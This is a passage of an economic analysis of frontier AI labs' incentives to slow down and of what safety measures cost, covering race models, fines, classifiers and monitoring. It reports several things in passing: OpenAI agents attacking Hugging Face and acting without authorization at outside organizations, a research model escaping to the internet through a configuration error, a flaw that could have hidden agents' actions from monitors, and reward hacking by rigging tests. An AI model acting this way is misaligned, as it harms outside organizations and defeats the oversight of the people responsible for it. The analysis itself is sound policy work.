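Supporters of speed also worry that foreign labs would overtake American ones. If Congress slowed every US lab and China slowed none, the rule would bind a US lab's domestic rivals but not its Chinese ones. Amodei used to make this argument, writing that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down, and he still opposes a complete pause partly for this reason. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei now answers that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back, such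 as limits on chip exports. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China has called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic", so an agreement that includes China does not look close.

### When a lab will accept one more month

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the difference between labs acting alone and acting together. The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its compute among customers, safety research and research on more capable models, but chooses only how much goes to the last.

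A catastrophe at any lab destroys the future value of them all. If there is none, each lab keeps a business worth $B$ and one of them also wins a prize worth $\Pi$. A lab tries to maximize

$$e^{-H}\,e^{-rT}\,(\Pi p + B)$$

Here $H$ is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period, so $e^{-H}$ is the chance that no catastrophe happens in that time. $T$ is the number of months the lab takes, $r$ is its monthly discount rate and $p$ is its chance of winning the prize.

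Suppose three equally matched labs each have a business worth $100 billion and compete for a prize of $300 billion. The dollar amounts are invented, but the ratio between them comes from Gan. Each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, so its business and its chance at the prize are together worth $200 billion. A lab that delays by a month bears two costs.

It gets its money later. At a discount rate of 0.25 percent a month, that costs it $0.5 billion.

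It also becomes less likely to win. In the model, a month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against each rival by $e^{\kappa}$, and Gan sets $\kappa$ at 0.075, which makes this about 8 percent. A month's delay lowers the lab's chance of winning by $\kappa p(1-p)$, or about 1.7 percentage points, which is worth $5 billion. As a share of the lab's stake this loss is

$$\frac{\kappa (N-1)\pi}{N}$$

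where $N$ is the number of labs and $\pi$ is the prize as a share of everything the industry stands to earn, here 0.5. The loss comes to 2.5 percent of the stake. With the cost of waiting, the month costs the lab 2.75 percent, or $5.5 billion.

In return, the lab gets a lower risk of catastrophe. Let $V$ be the amount by which $H$ falls if every lab delays by a month. One lab out of $N$ carries only its share of the danger, so its delay lowers $H$ by $V/N$. It will accept the delay if

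$$\frac{V}{N} \ge r + \frac{\kappa (N-1)\pi}{N}$$

Multiplying both sides by $N$ gives the condition that Gan calls the racing hurdle:

$$V \ge Nr + \kappa (N-1)\pi$$

With Gan's numbers, the racing hurdle is $3 \times 0.25 + 7.5 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 8.25$ percent a month. If a common rule delays all the labs by a month, nobody's odds change, and each lab benefits from the whole reduction in risk. The delay is then worth accepting if $V$ is at least $r$, or 0.25 percent, which is 1/33 of the racing hurdle.

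If a month's delay by all three labs would lower $H$ by 3 percentage points, a lab that waited alone would lower it by only 1 point. Waiting alone would save that lab about $2 billion in expected losses but cost it $5.5 billion, so it would not wait. If all three waited, each would save about $6 billion at a cost of $0.5 billion.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

Gan then works out how fast the labs would go under different conditions. The table gives the share of compute that each lab puts into capability research, the length of the takeoff period, and the chance of a catastrophe during it.

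| | Research share | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | about 37 | 33% |
| No advantage in the contest from speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. Capability still advances because the labs' total compute doubles every six months. Safety research also continues, and in the model a year of it removes almost two-thirds of the danger at every later stage. Each extra month of delay is worth less than the one before because less danger remains, but under a common rule the labs keep accepting delay until another month is worth only 0.25 percent. This outcome also maximizes the labs' combined profit, which doesn't count the harm a catastrophe would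 do to everyone else or what the public would lose by waiting for better AI.

The externality and the contest for the prize both make catastrophe more likely when labs race than under the common rule. Removing the contest first cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the externality first cuts the chance to 33 percent, and the contest then accounts for the remaining 39 percent of the gap. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap.

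The order matters so much because each force strengthens the other. A lab that counts only a third of the danger it adds gives its gains from speed, including better odds of the prize, three times as much weight relative to that danger. If it counted all the danger, its hurdle would be 2.75 percent instead of 8.25 percent. A policy that dealt with either force alone would therefore achieve a good deal. But full liability would do less than the 33 percent figure implies if a catastrophe bankrupted the lab.

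### How much the numbers depend on the inputs

The first row of the table is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose $\kappa$ so that labs in the model would put half their compute into research. The other rows show what follows if labs are racing that fast and the danger is that great, and are not estimates of what any company is doing.

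Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give much lower median risks, 5 to 10 percent, although they did not cover a full-speed takeoff. When Gan starts from a risk of 25 percent instead of 75, a common rule lowers it to 3.8 percent, and the racing hurdle is about 7 times the common one instead of 33 times. The contest then explains 44 percent of the gap on average, so the externality now accounts for the larger part. Below a risk of about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, because the labs would put more than half their compute into research even without a prize.

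Gan also assumes the benefit of waiting, setting the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If safety researchers learned nothing during a delay, waiting would only lengthen the time that people were exposed to dangerous AI, so racing labs would not slow down and a common rule would not make them. Amodei similarly says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI could go wrong.

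The labs' willingness to wait may depend most on the value of a head start. With $\kappa$ at 0.075, a lab a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize. If a head start counted for half as much, racing labs would put 8 percent of their compute into research and the risk would be 49 percent. If it counted for twice as much, they would put in 95 percent, the most the model allows, and the risk would be 81 percent. Since the lead changed within months in 2026, the lower value for a head start might fit today's market better, but automated research could make a head start worth more.

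Adding rivals also makes each lab less willing to wait, which is similar to what Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors find using a different method. The risk is 53 percent with two labs and 81 percent with four or five.

Gan's labs also earn nothing from customers while they develop AI. Real labs do, and they are short of chips. If they all cut their research together, they could use the freed chips to serve customers, and their profit might rise for a while. A shared delay would then cost them less than it seems, at least until customers wanted better models.

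### One lab that slows down alone

Suppose one of the three labs cuts its research to 0.06 percent and the others remain free to respond. In Gan's model, the others slow down from 50 to 35 percent, perhaps because they have one fewer serious rival. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. By the model's formulas, the careful lab's chance of winning the prize would fall from one in three to about 1 percent.

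A milder sacrifice reduces the risk less. If one lab alone cut its research to 10 percent, the risk would fall to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three did so.

Anthropic's six-week training delay is smaller still. If the delay made the company six weeks late in a race like Gan's, its chance of winning would fall from 33 to about 31 percent, an expected loss of roughly $7 billion on the hypothetical $300 billion prize. A company might accept that loss to set an example or persuade a government, but few would accept it every six weeks.

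Voluntary promises to slow down don't last in this model, because any lab that has slowed would gain by speeding up again. This result depends on the labs choosing a speed once and keeping to it. Labs that can watch each other, as in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, can sometimes keep to a slower pace. Amodei's embedded evaluators could help by letting one lab know that another had kept its word, though they don't slow anyone down themselves.

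Some labs have made conditional promises of this kind. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes a leading AI company as expecting to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. The article warns that such an agreement might break competition law, and that even uncertainty about the law discourages labs from cooperating on safety. Competitors that jointly delay a new product can look like a cartel, particularly if the delay earns them more from their existing products. Gan suggests that the authorities could treat agreements on research speed and safety standards differently from agreements on prices or output. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination will need government support.

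In Gan's model, the race also slows if every lab publishes its capability research immediately. No lab can then get ahead, and because each lab's work advances the whole industry, each takes into account all the danger it adds. Labs slow to the same pace as under a common rule. This complicates the case for restricting open models on safety grounds. But publishing a few months late would restore part of a lab's head start, and Gan leaves out foreign rivals and others who would read the published findings.

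### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan's account of the text lists four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' abilities and alignment in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats. A separate internal team will make sure these controls work, an independent outside auditor or evaluator will check them, and an independent committee of the board will oversee the results. The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards.

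The accord is voluntary. The Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that it was described as "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, more bluntly summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories say they are "committed to doing this" and that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later. The text contains no penalties, does not require companies to publish audit results, and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI.

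The companies agreed to measures with fixed costs but did not agree to delays. This is consistent with the view that labs readily accept cheap measures but accept expensive ones only under a rule. The agreement is an imperfect test of this view because the government they signed with also opposed slowing down.

More safety work can also lead labs to go faster. In Gan's model, a lab that has made its research safer loses less by speeding up. Suppose safety research became 25 percent more productive. If labs kept using half of their compute for research, the risk would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But they would raise that share to 61 percent, and the risk would fall only to 66 percent, so about a quarter of the improvement would be lost. For the larger productivity gains that Gan tries, up to a third of the improvement is lost.

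The same happens if a rule makes labs put more compute into safety without limiting their speed. In Gan's model, if every lab had to put 25 percent of its compute into safety instead of 5 percent, labs would stop using compute to serve customers and put the remaining 75 percent into research. The risk would still fall to 54 percent, but adding a common rule on speed would bring it down to 4 percent. The accord doesn't require anything like 25 percent, and Gan's model doesn't cover whether the accord's audits would catch a dangerous AI system before release. A real lab also couldn't stop serving customers, so Gan's model probably exaggerates how far labs would speed up.

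### Fines compared with revenue

Some binding rules already exist. California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework describing the dangers they test for and what they will do about them. Developers must also follow the framework and report serious incidents to the state, which can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

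The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Those duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission's power to fine developers began on August 2, 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

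Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $184 million a day, or $128,000 a minute.

| Maximum fine | Amount | Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter rate |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| AI Act, based on 2025 revenue | $138 million | 18 hours |
| AI Act, based on a year at the third-quarter rate | $2.0 billion | 11 days |

The maximum European fine is 3% of a lab's revenue in the previous year, or about 11 days' worth, so unlike California's, it grows with the lab. But it lags when a company is growing very fast. In 2026, the European maximum for Anthropic is less than a day of its current revenue.

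Whether a fine of 11 days' revenue is enough to make a lab comply depends on what the law requires. The 30-day delay in the first section's example cost a lab $1.2 billion in sales, or six days' revenue. If a law required that delay and the fine for ignoring it was 3 percent of yearly revenue, a lab with $73 billion in revenue would face a fine of $2.2 billion. It would obey if it thought the chance of being fined was above 55 percent. If its revenue had doubled since the year before and the fine was based on that earlier year, the maximum fine would be only $1.1 billion, and the lab would lose less money by ignoring the law even if it was certain to be fined. A fine of $1 million would not change the lab's decision in either case.

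Neither law requires such a delay, though. The measures they do require, such as publishing a framework or reporting an incident, cost far less, so smaller fines can be enough to secure compliance. A company preparing to sell shares might also fear the publicity of a violation more than the fine. Under the AI Act, the Commission can also impose a stronger sanction by restricting a model's sale in the EU or ordering its withdrawal. Losing European customers for a few months could easily cost a lab more than 3 percent of its revenue.

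### Who has to obey, and what is left to win

A rule can make AI less safe if it applies to the wrong companies. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a developer that builds a general-purpose AI model and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Both can spend money on safety, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the finished product.

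A weak safety rule that binds only the specialist can make a product less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without any rule the developer would provide 6 units of safety and the specialist would add 2, for a total of 8. A rule then requires the specialist to bring the total to at least 7. The developer can now cut its contribution to 3, because the specialist will have to add the other 4 to stay in business. The product meets the standard, but its total safety has fallen from 8 to 7.

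Laufer and his co-authors also find that a stronger standard for both companies can leave both better off, because each might be willing to spend more on safety if it could count on the other not to cut back. The standard in this case binds a supplier and its customer rather than two rivals. SB 53 avoids the mistake that the paper describes because it applies to the developers of frontier models, whereas a law that regulated AI only where hospitals or banks used it would make that mistake.

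A government or the labs themselves could also make winning less valuable without slowing research. Under a windfall clause, a company promises to give away part of any extremely large profits it later makes. In Armstrong's race model, this narrows the gap between the winner and the losers, so firms have less to gain by cutting safety.

In the earlier race, the winner earns $100 billion and each loser earns $20 billion. With five firms, the chance of disaster was 75 percent and each firm's expected profit was about $9 billion. If a windfall clause required the winner to give away everything above $25 billion, all five would take full precautions and each firm's expected profit would rise to $21 billion. With only two firms, a clause requiring the winner to give away everything above $40 billion would also lead both to take full precautions, but each firm's expected profit would fall from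 $37.5 billion to $30 billion. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* similarly finds that firms gain from joining in many scenarios, and more often when the race is more dangerous.

Gan's model gives a less dramatic result. If a clause removed two-thirds of the prize, the prize's share of the industry's value would fall from a half to a quarter. Racing labs would then put 8 percent of their compute into research, and the risk would fall from 75 to 49 percent. That is a bigger reduction than one lab achieves when it acts alone and almost stops its research, and no one has to monitor how fast the labs are working.

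Someone would have to monitor the labs' profits instead, and a lab could hide some of its gains by using its best model in its own businesses. A clause would also have to cover the main rivals, or a lab that signed it would have trouble competing for investment with those that hadn't. At the November share price, the valuation example implied that Anthropic would earn about $106 billion a year after tax by 2031. A clause that took half of profits above $50 billion would remove $28 billion of that, or about a quarter of the profit its shareholders had paid for.

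## What safety measures have cost AI companies so far

People often expect labs to pay for safety when they are thinking of a testing team, and to refuse when they are thinking of a long delay. Most of the costs in the examples so far were hypothetical. Real figures are scarce and vary in quality. Researchers have measured the cost of some safeguards, but most information about delays comes from the labs' own statements, and outsiders have had to guess at staff numbers.

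### Screening requests and answers

A lab can run a smaller AI model alongside its main one to screen users' requests and the main model's answers, and block dangerous exchanges. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional Classifiers. Screening uses compute whenever a customer uses the model, so its cost grows with sales, unlike the cost of a testing team.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first practical version of the system added 23.7 percent to the compute needed to run the model. The researchers had already reduced the added compute by building the classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku instead of the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In a test on 5,000 conversations from free and paying users of Anthropic's chatbot, the system raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. That is only 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.6 points.

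A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a two-stage system that uses much less compute. A linear probe, a simple detector that reads the main model's internal activity, checks every exchange and sends only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The probe adds almost no compute because the main model has already done most of the computation. The system uses about a fortieth of the compute needed to run a large classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05 percent of real traffic. Anthropic put the added compute at about 1 percent.

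Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, and that 40 percent of its compute spending in 2025 went on serving customers. If that share has held, serving costs about $16 billion a year. Screening all customer traffic would then cost roughly $3.8 billion a year with the first system and $160 million with the second. A lab that relied on the early 2025 cost of screening would have greatly overestimated the cost a year later.

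Refusals also cost sales. If revenue fell in proportion to refused requests, a refusal rate of 0.38 percent would cost Anthropic about $260 million a year at its third-quarter revenue rate, and a refusal rate of 0.05 percent would cost about $34 million. Some of the blocked requests were presumably dangerous, so not all of this loss would come from mistaken refusals. The loss also depends on which customers are refused. A law firm would never notice the filter, but a vaccine company whose questions it blocks every day might move its whole account to a rival.

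Anthropic gives up more money when it turns customers away entirely. Customers it later found to be violating its policies brought in about $2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and its dispute with the Pentagon put hundreds of millions of dollars more at risk.

### Watching models during training

OpenAI also monitors its models while it trains and tests them. The company estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that this takes compute equal to roughly 20 percent of the inference compute (used to run a model, not update it) being monitored, though the share varies a lot between tasks.

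The 20 percent applies to only some of OpenAI's compute. The company requires monitoring for training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools, and for any use of its Astra model with tools. If a training project cost $1 billion, with $600 million spent on running the model and the rest on updating it, monitoring would add 20 percent of the $600 million, or $120 million.

OpenAI's system also starts with cheap detectors that read the model's internal activity and passes suspicious cases to more expensive AI investigators. These investigators must examine an agent's whole sequence of actions, which is probably one reason the system costs so much more than Anthropic's filter. Better engineering might lower its cost in the same way, but the cost could also rise because outside reviewers have found gaps. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)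 reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its safeguards.

### Does safety training make a model less capable?

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests could lower the product's quality by making the model worse at other work. Two academic studies tested this on open-weight reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that two models kept their performance on six reasoning benchmarks after training on examples of reasoning about safety before responding. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu, Ilhan and colleagues, 2025) found that safety training did reduce reasoning accuracy, and that training on short, direct refusals reduced it more than training on examples with longer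 reasoning.

The size of the loss therefore seems to depend on how a lab does the safety training. Both studies added this training to finished models, but frontier labs can include it at several stages, so the results may not apply to the labs' best models.

Some safety training probably makes a product better. OpenAI says it now does more to train its strongest models to be honest about their limitations and to avoid reward hacking, which means earning a high score in training without doing the task. A programmer would pay less for an agent that rigs the tests so its code seems to work. To measure the net effect of safety training, a lab would have to train the same model twice, once with it and once without. That would be expensive for a frontier model, and the lab would have to guard the less safe copy.

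### How many people work on safety

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Olson (March 2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe "might fit on a single transatlantic flight", which Olson calls a rough estimate. Olson also compares investment in "safety-oriented roles" to a rounding error beside spending on more powerful systems.

A large airliner holds perhaps 350 people. If each cost $1.5 million a year in pay and overheads (a guess), the total would be about $525 million, or around half a percent of Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annual revenue at the third-quarter rate. This excludes the compute they use, which could easily cost more than their salaries.

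Amodei gave a very different impression in the September essay, writing that Anthropic had always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI risks, but he gave no number. These efforts covered studying and addressing the risks, informing the public about them and arguing for regulation. Amodei and Olson could both be right, because a count of safety job titles would leave out much of this work, as well as an engineer who spends half the week securing the company's servers.

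Anthropic has since given one firmer number, saying it is moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and other projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. If Olson's estimate was about right in March, this is a large addition. At $1.5 million each, 100 people cost $150 million a year, but Anthropic was already paying them. By moving them, it gives up the work they would otherwise have done on more capable models. That work could be worth much more than their pay, because the lab's revenue follows the quality of its latest model.

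### OpenAI's pause in August

One of the two triggers for OpenAI's first pause was its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July. Immediately afterwards, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It restored a restricted way of running code fairly quickly, then reviewed each kind of work separately.

The second came on August 7, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. OpenAI's safety framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

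On August 18 OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This kind of training rewards a model for good results on the tasks it attempts. OpenAI said that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, and that some of the research it had halted after the Hugging Face attack had resumed under new controls. The full delay was longer than two weeks, because OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on August 18, along with many other tasks that did not yet meet the new security rules.

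OpenAI writes that the tighter security has brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no figure for either. No loss is visible in its sales. Astra was on the market by September 11, and demand was so high that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to save computing capacity, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Revenue for the quarter rose by almost half. OpenAI might have earned more by launching Astra in August, but its shortage of chips would have limited the gain.

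The shortage also makes OpenAI's motives harder to judge. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, suggests that labs might be slowing down to control their spending before going public, or because they have run out of compute, but allows that they may be worried by what they see. If a lack of chips caused the pause, it would have cost OpenAI little and would show little about its willingness to pay for safety.

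Still, OpenAI paused while its closest rival did not. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models did not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, which gave OpenAI a reason to avoid falling behind. OpenAI's pause counts against the claim that no lab will slow down alone. It is weaker evidence that a lab would accept a long delay, since The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* notes that neither company was stopping.

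### OpenAI's pause in September

In mid-September, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that shifting the company's focus to safety would have a cost but be worth it to keep people's confidence, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026). Within days the company paused again, stopping training of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the pause also covered the company's internal use of its most advanced models.

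OpenAI spent the 11 days strengthening its defenses. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, so the work also benefited people outside OpenAI. Safety staff kept working on policy, and on September 28 the company published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that labs should have structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. If OpenAI applies this strictly, future runs could face a small delay even when nothing has gone wrong.

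The commercial effect is again hard to see. OpenAI's annualized revenue stopped growing in October and November, but press reports link this to the poor reception of GPT-6.2. Nobody outside the company can tell whether 11 more days of training would have made that model better.

OpenAI also had selfish reasons for both pauses. Reuters reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. Any of them might sue or stop buying from OpenAI, and another escape could have affected more organizations. The pauses therefore reduced OpenAI's own expected losses as well as the harm to outsiders.

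### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus for potential investors that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier model to protect the model's weights from theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Pretraining is the first major stage of training, and the weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. The prospectus also warns that safety measures may slow Anthropic's progress compared with its rivals and affect its revenue growth.

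Amodei gave more detail on November 30, as quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. This is probably the delay described in the prospectus. Amodei said no incident had prompted it and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

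Anthropic kept selling its existing models while it delayed training its latest one over safety concerns. Its share offering raised a record $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). Investors do not seem to have minded the delay, since the shares opened 34 percent above the offer price and had gained more by early December. But the rising share price does not show that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because investors were also reacting to everything else in the prospectus. Any lost sales would come in 2027, when customers would otherwise have had the new model.

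A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the six-week delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and already planned to spend the next weeks on later stages of training. Another reader replied that if Anthropic was using the announcement as cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it. Neither reader had inside information. To settle the question, Anthropic would need to show the schedule it had before the decision and how it used its chips during the six weeks.

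### A rough price for six weeks

Pricing Anthropic's delay takes several assumptions. Suppose that the new model would add 20 percent to revenue, that revenue stays at the third-quarter rate of $184 million a day, and that a six-week delay in training makes the release six weeks late. Suppose also that the sales are lost for good and that the model stays competitive until the same date as it would have otherwise. The delay then costs

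$$0.20 \times 184 \times 42 \approx 1{,}550$$

or about $1.5 billion in sales. At a margin of 30 percent after compute costs, which is an estimate for OpenAI in 2025, the lost profit is about $460 million. If Anthropic has to pay for the chips regardless, the loss is closer to the full $1.5 billion.

Other reasonable assumptions give very different estimates. If the model added only 10 percent to revenue and Anthropic made up half the lost time, the delay would cost about $390 million in sales. If the model added 50 percent and revenue had doubled by the launch, it would cost $7.7 billion.

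Anthropic can also use the idle pretraining chips for other work. In the third quarter it spent $5.0 billion on compute rented at short notice, or about $2.3 billion every six weeks. If the idle chips replaced a tenth of that six-week spending, the company would save $230 million, half of the lost profit at the 30 percent margin. However, the estimate leaves out any lasting damage to Anthropic's competitive position.

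| Measure at Anthropic's 2026 scale | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| 100 safety staff | $150 million a year |
| Screening all traffic, 2026 system | $160 million a year |
| Screening all traffic, 2025 system | $3.8 billion a year |
| One six-week delay | $460 million to $1.5 billion |

Of these measures, only the staff have a fixed cost. On the central assumptions, a six-week delay costs as much as employing 100 safety researchers for three to ten years. This supports the view that labs will find delay harder to accept than testing or research. But the first screening system would have cost more in a year than the delay. A safeguard that runs on every request can therefore also be very expensive until engineers make it efficient.

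### What the labs would have to disclose

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes a total for safety spending. Even with full access to the accounts, an outsider would struggle to calculate one, because much of the work also serves the business. Protecting model weights, for example, keeps a dangerous model away from criminals and also stops rivals from copying a product that cost billions of dollars to develop. If a lab spends $300 million on security but would have spent $200 million just to protect its trade secrets, safety has cost it $100 million. Counting the full $300 million as safety spending would overstate the lab's willingness to sacrifice profit, and counting none of it would understate that willingness.

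The most useful disclosure would be how labs divide their compute among serving customers, making models more capable, monitoring and screening, and safety research. Compute is their largest cost, and measuring it is easier than classifying the work of an engineer with several duties. Labs could also report staff hours spent on safety, using a shared definition, and list separately the work they would have done anyway for commercial reasons. Refusal rates by type of customer would show whether filters drive away a few valuable buyers.

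To show what a delay cost, a lab would need to record its planned training and release dates before deciding to wait, then publish the actual dates and how it used its chips in between. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators employee-like access. Such evaluators could check the records while the plans stayed private for as long as rivals could profit from them.

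## Whether AI companies spend less on safety when competition intensifies

No frontier lab publishes its total safety spending, so outsiders cannot check whether it falls as competition rises. People who argue that competition has made labs less careful cite broken promises, leaked accounts of rushed testing, and weaker published policies. Several of these cases show a decline, but it is harder to show that competition caused it.

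### What would count as evidence

Competition has become much fiercer by one rough measure, which is how long a lab's best model stays ahead. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year, while GPT-5 arguably lost its lead within three months in 2025.

Safety effort could mean dollars, a share of the budget, days of testing, or a willingness to delay a release, and these can move in opposite directions. Suppose a lab spends 5 percent of a $1 billion budget on safety, and two years later spends 2 percent of a $10 billion budget. Its safety spending has risen from $50 million to $200 million, but the share has fallen by more than half. Whether the lab has become less careful depends on how much more safety work its newer models need.

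A fall in safety spending as competition intensified would be weak evidence that one caused the other, because a lot else changed between 2023 and 2026. Models became more dangerous, labs became far richer, and the US government turned against regulation. Better evidence would be a cut soon after a rival's move, or larger cuts at the labs under the most competitive pressure. Insiders' accounts and companies' own explanations also help, although a company would rather blame its rivals than admit that a safety measure cost too much.

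### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work said that the team never got close to that amount and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for extra chips (Kahn, 2024, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*). In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

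The New Yorker later published estimates of the shortfall. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*, four people who worked on or closely with the team say it got 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute, and one researcher says most of that was on the oldest chips. Researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained, Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

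The 20 percent and the 1 to 2 percent are shares of different totals. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured by July 2023, and its total kept growing. Suppose that total doubled within a year. If the pledge meant a fifth of the 2023 amount every year, the team was due 10 percent of the new total and got a tenth to a fifth of that. If it meant 5 percent a year for four years, the team was due 2.5 percent and got 40 to 80 percent of that. One of Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never told the team which it meant. The pledge could also have meant very little compute for three years and most of it in the fourth, but OpenAI disbanded the team long before then.

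The team got less computing power than its members expected, but the timing is not clear evidence that competition was the cause. Most of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors fired Sam Altman and then had to take him back. Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost its most influential advocate. One source said the shortage had existed from the start. GPT-4 had no clear equal at either point. OpenAI may have been hurrying to protect its lead, but internal politics and demand for chips from profitable products could explain the refusals of the team's requests without any pressure from rivals.

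### Shorter tests and missing reports

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), on Investing.com, reports that the original story drew on eight people familiar with the matter, and that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, and newer models sometimes for less than a week. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeats the finding, but all three articles rely on the Financial Times, so they are one piece of evidence.

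OpenAI's explanation was automation. Its head of preparedness, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had struck "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Four days after the Financial Times story, the company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep up. It said experts would still do "deep dives" to check that those tests measured the right things.

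Automation could explain a large drop in testing days. Suppose a lab used to test one big model a year for 26 weeks, and now tests ten smaller updates a year for a week each. Its testing time has fallen by 96 percent per model and by about 60 percent in total. If software now does in one week what used to take three, the lab is doing slightly more testing than before.

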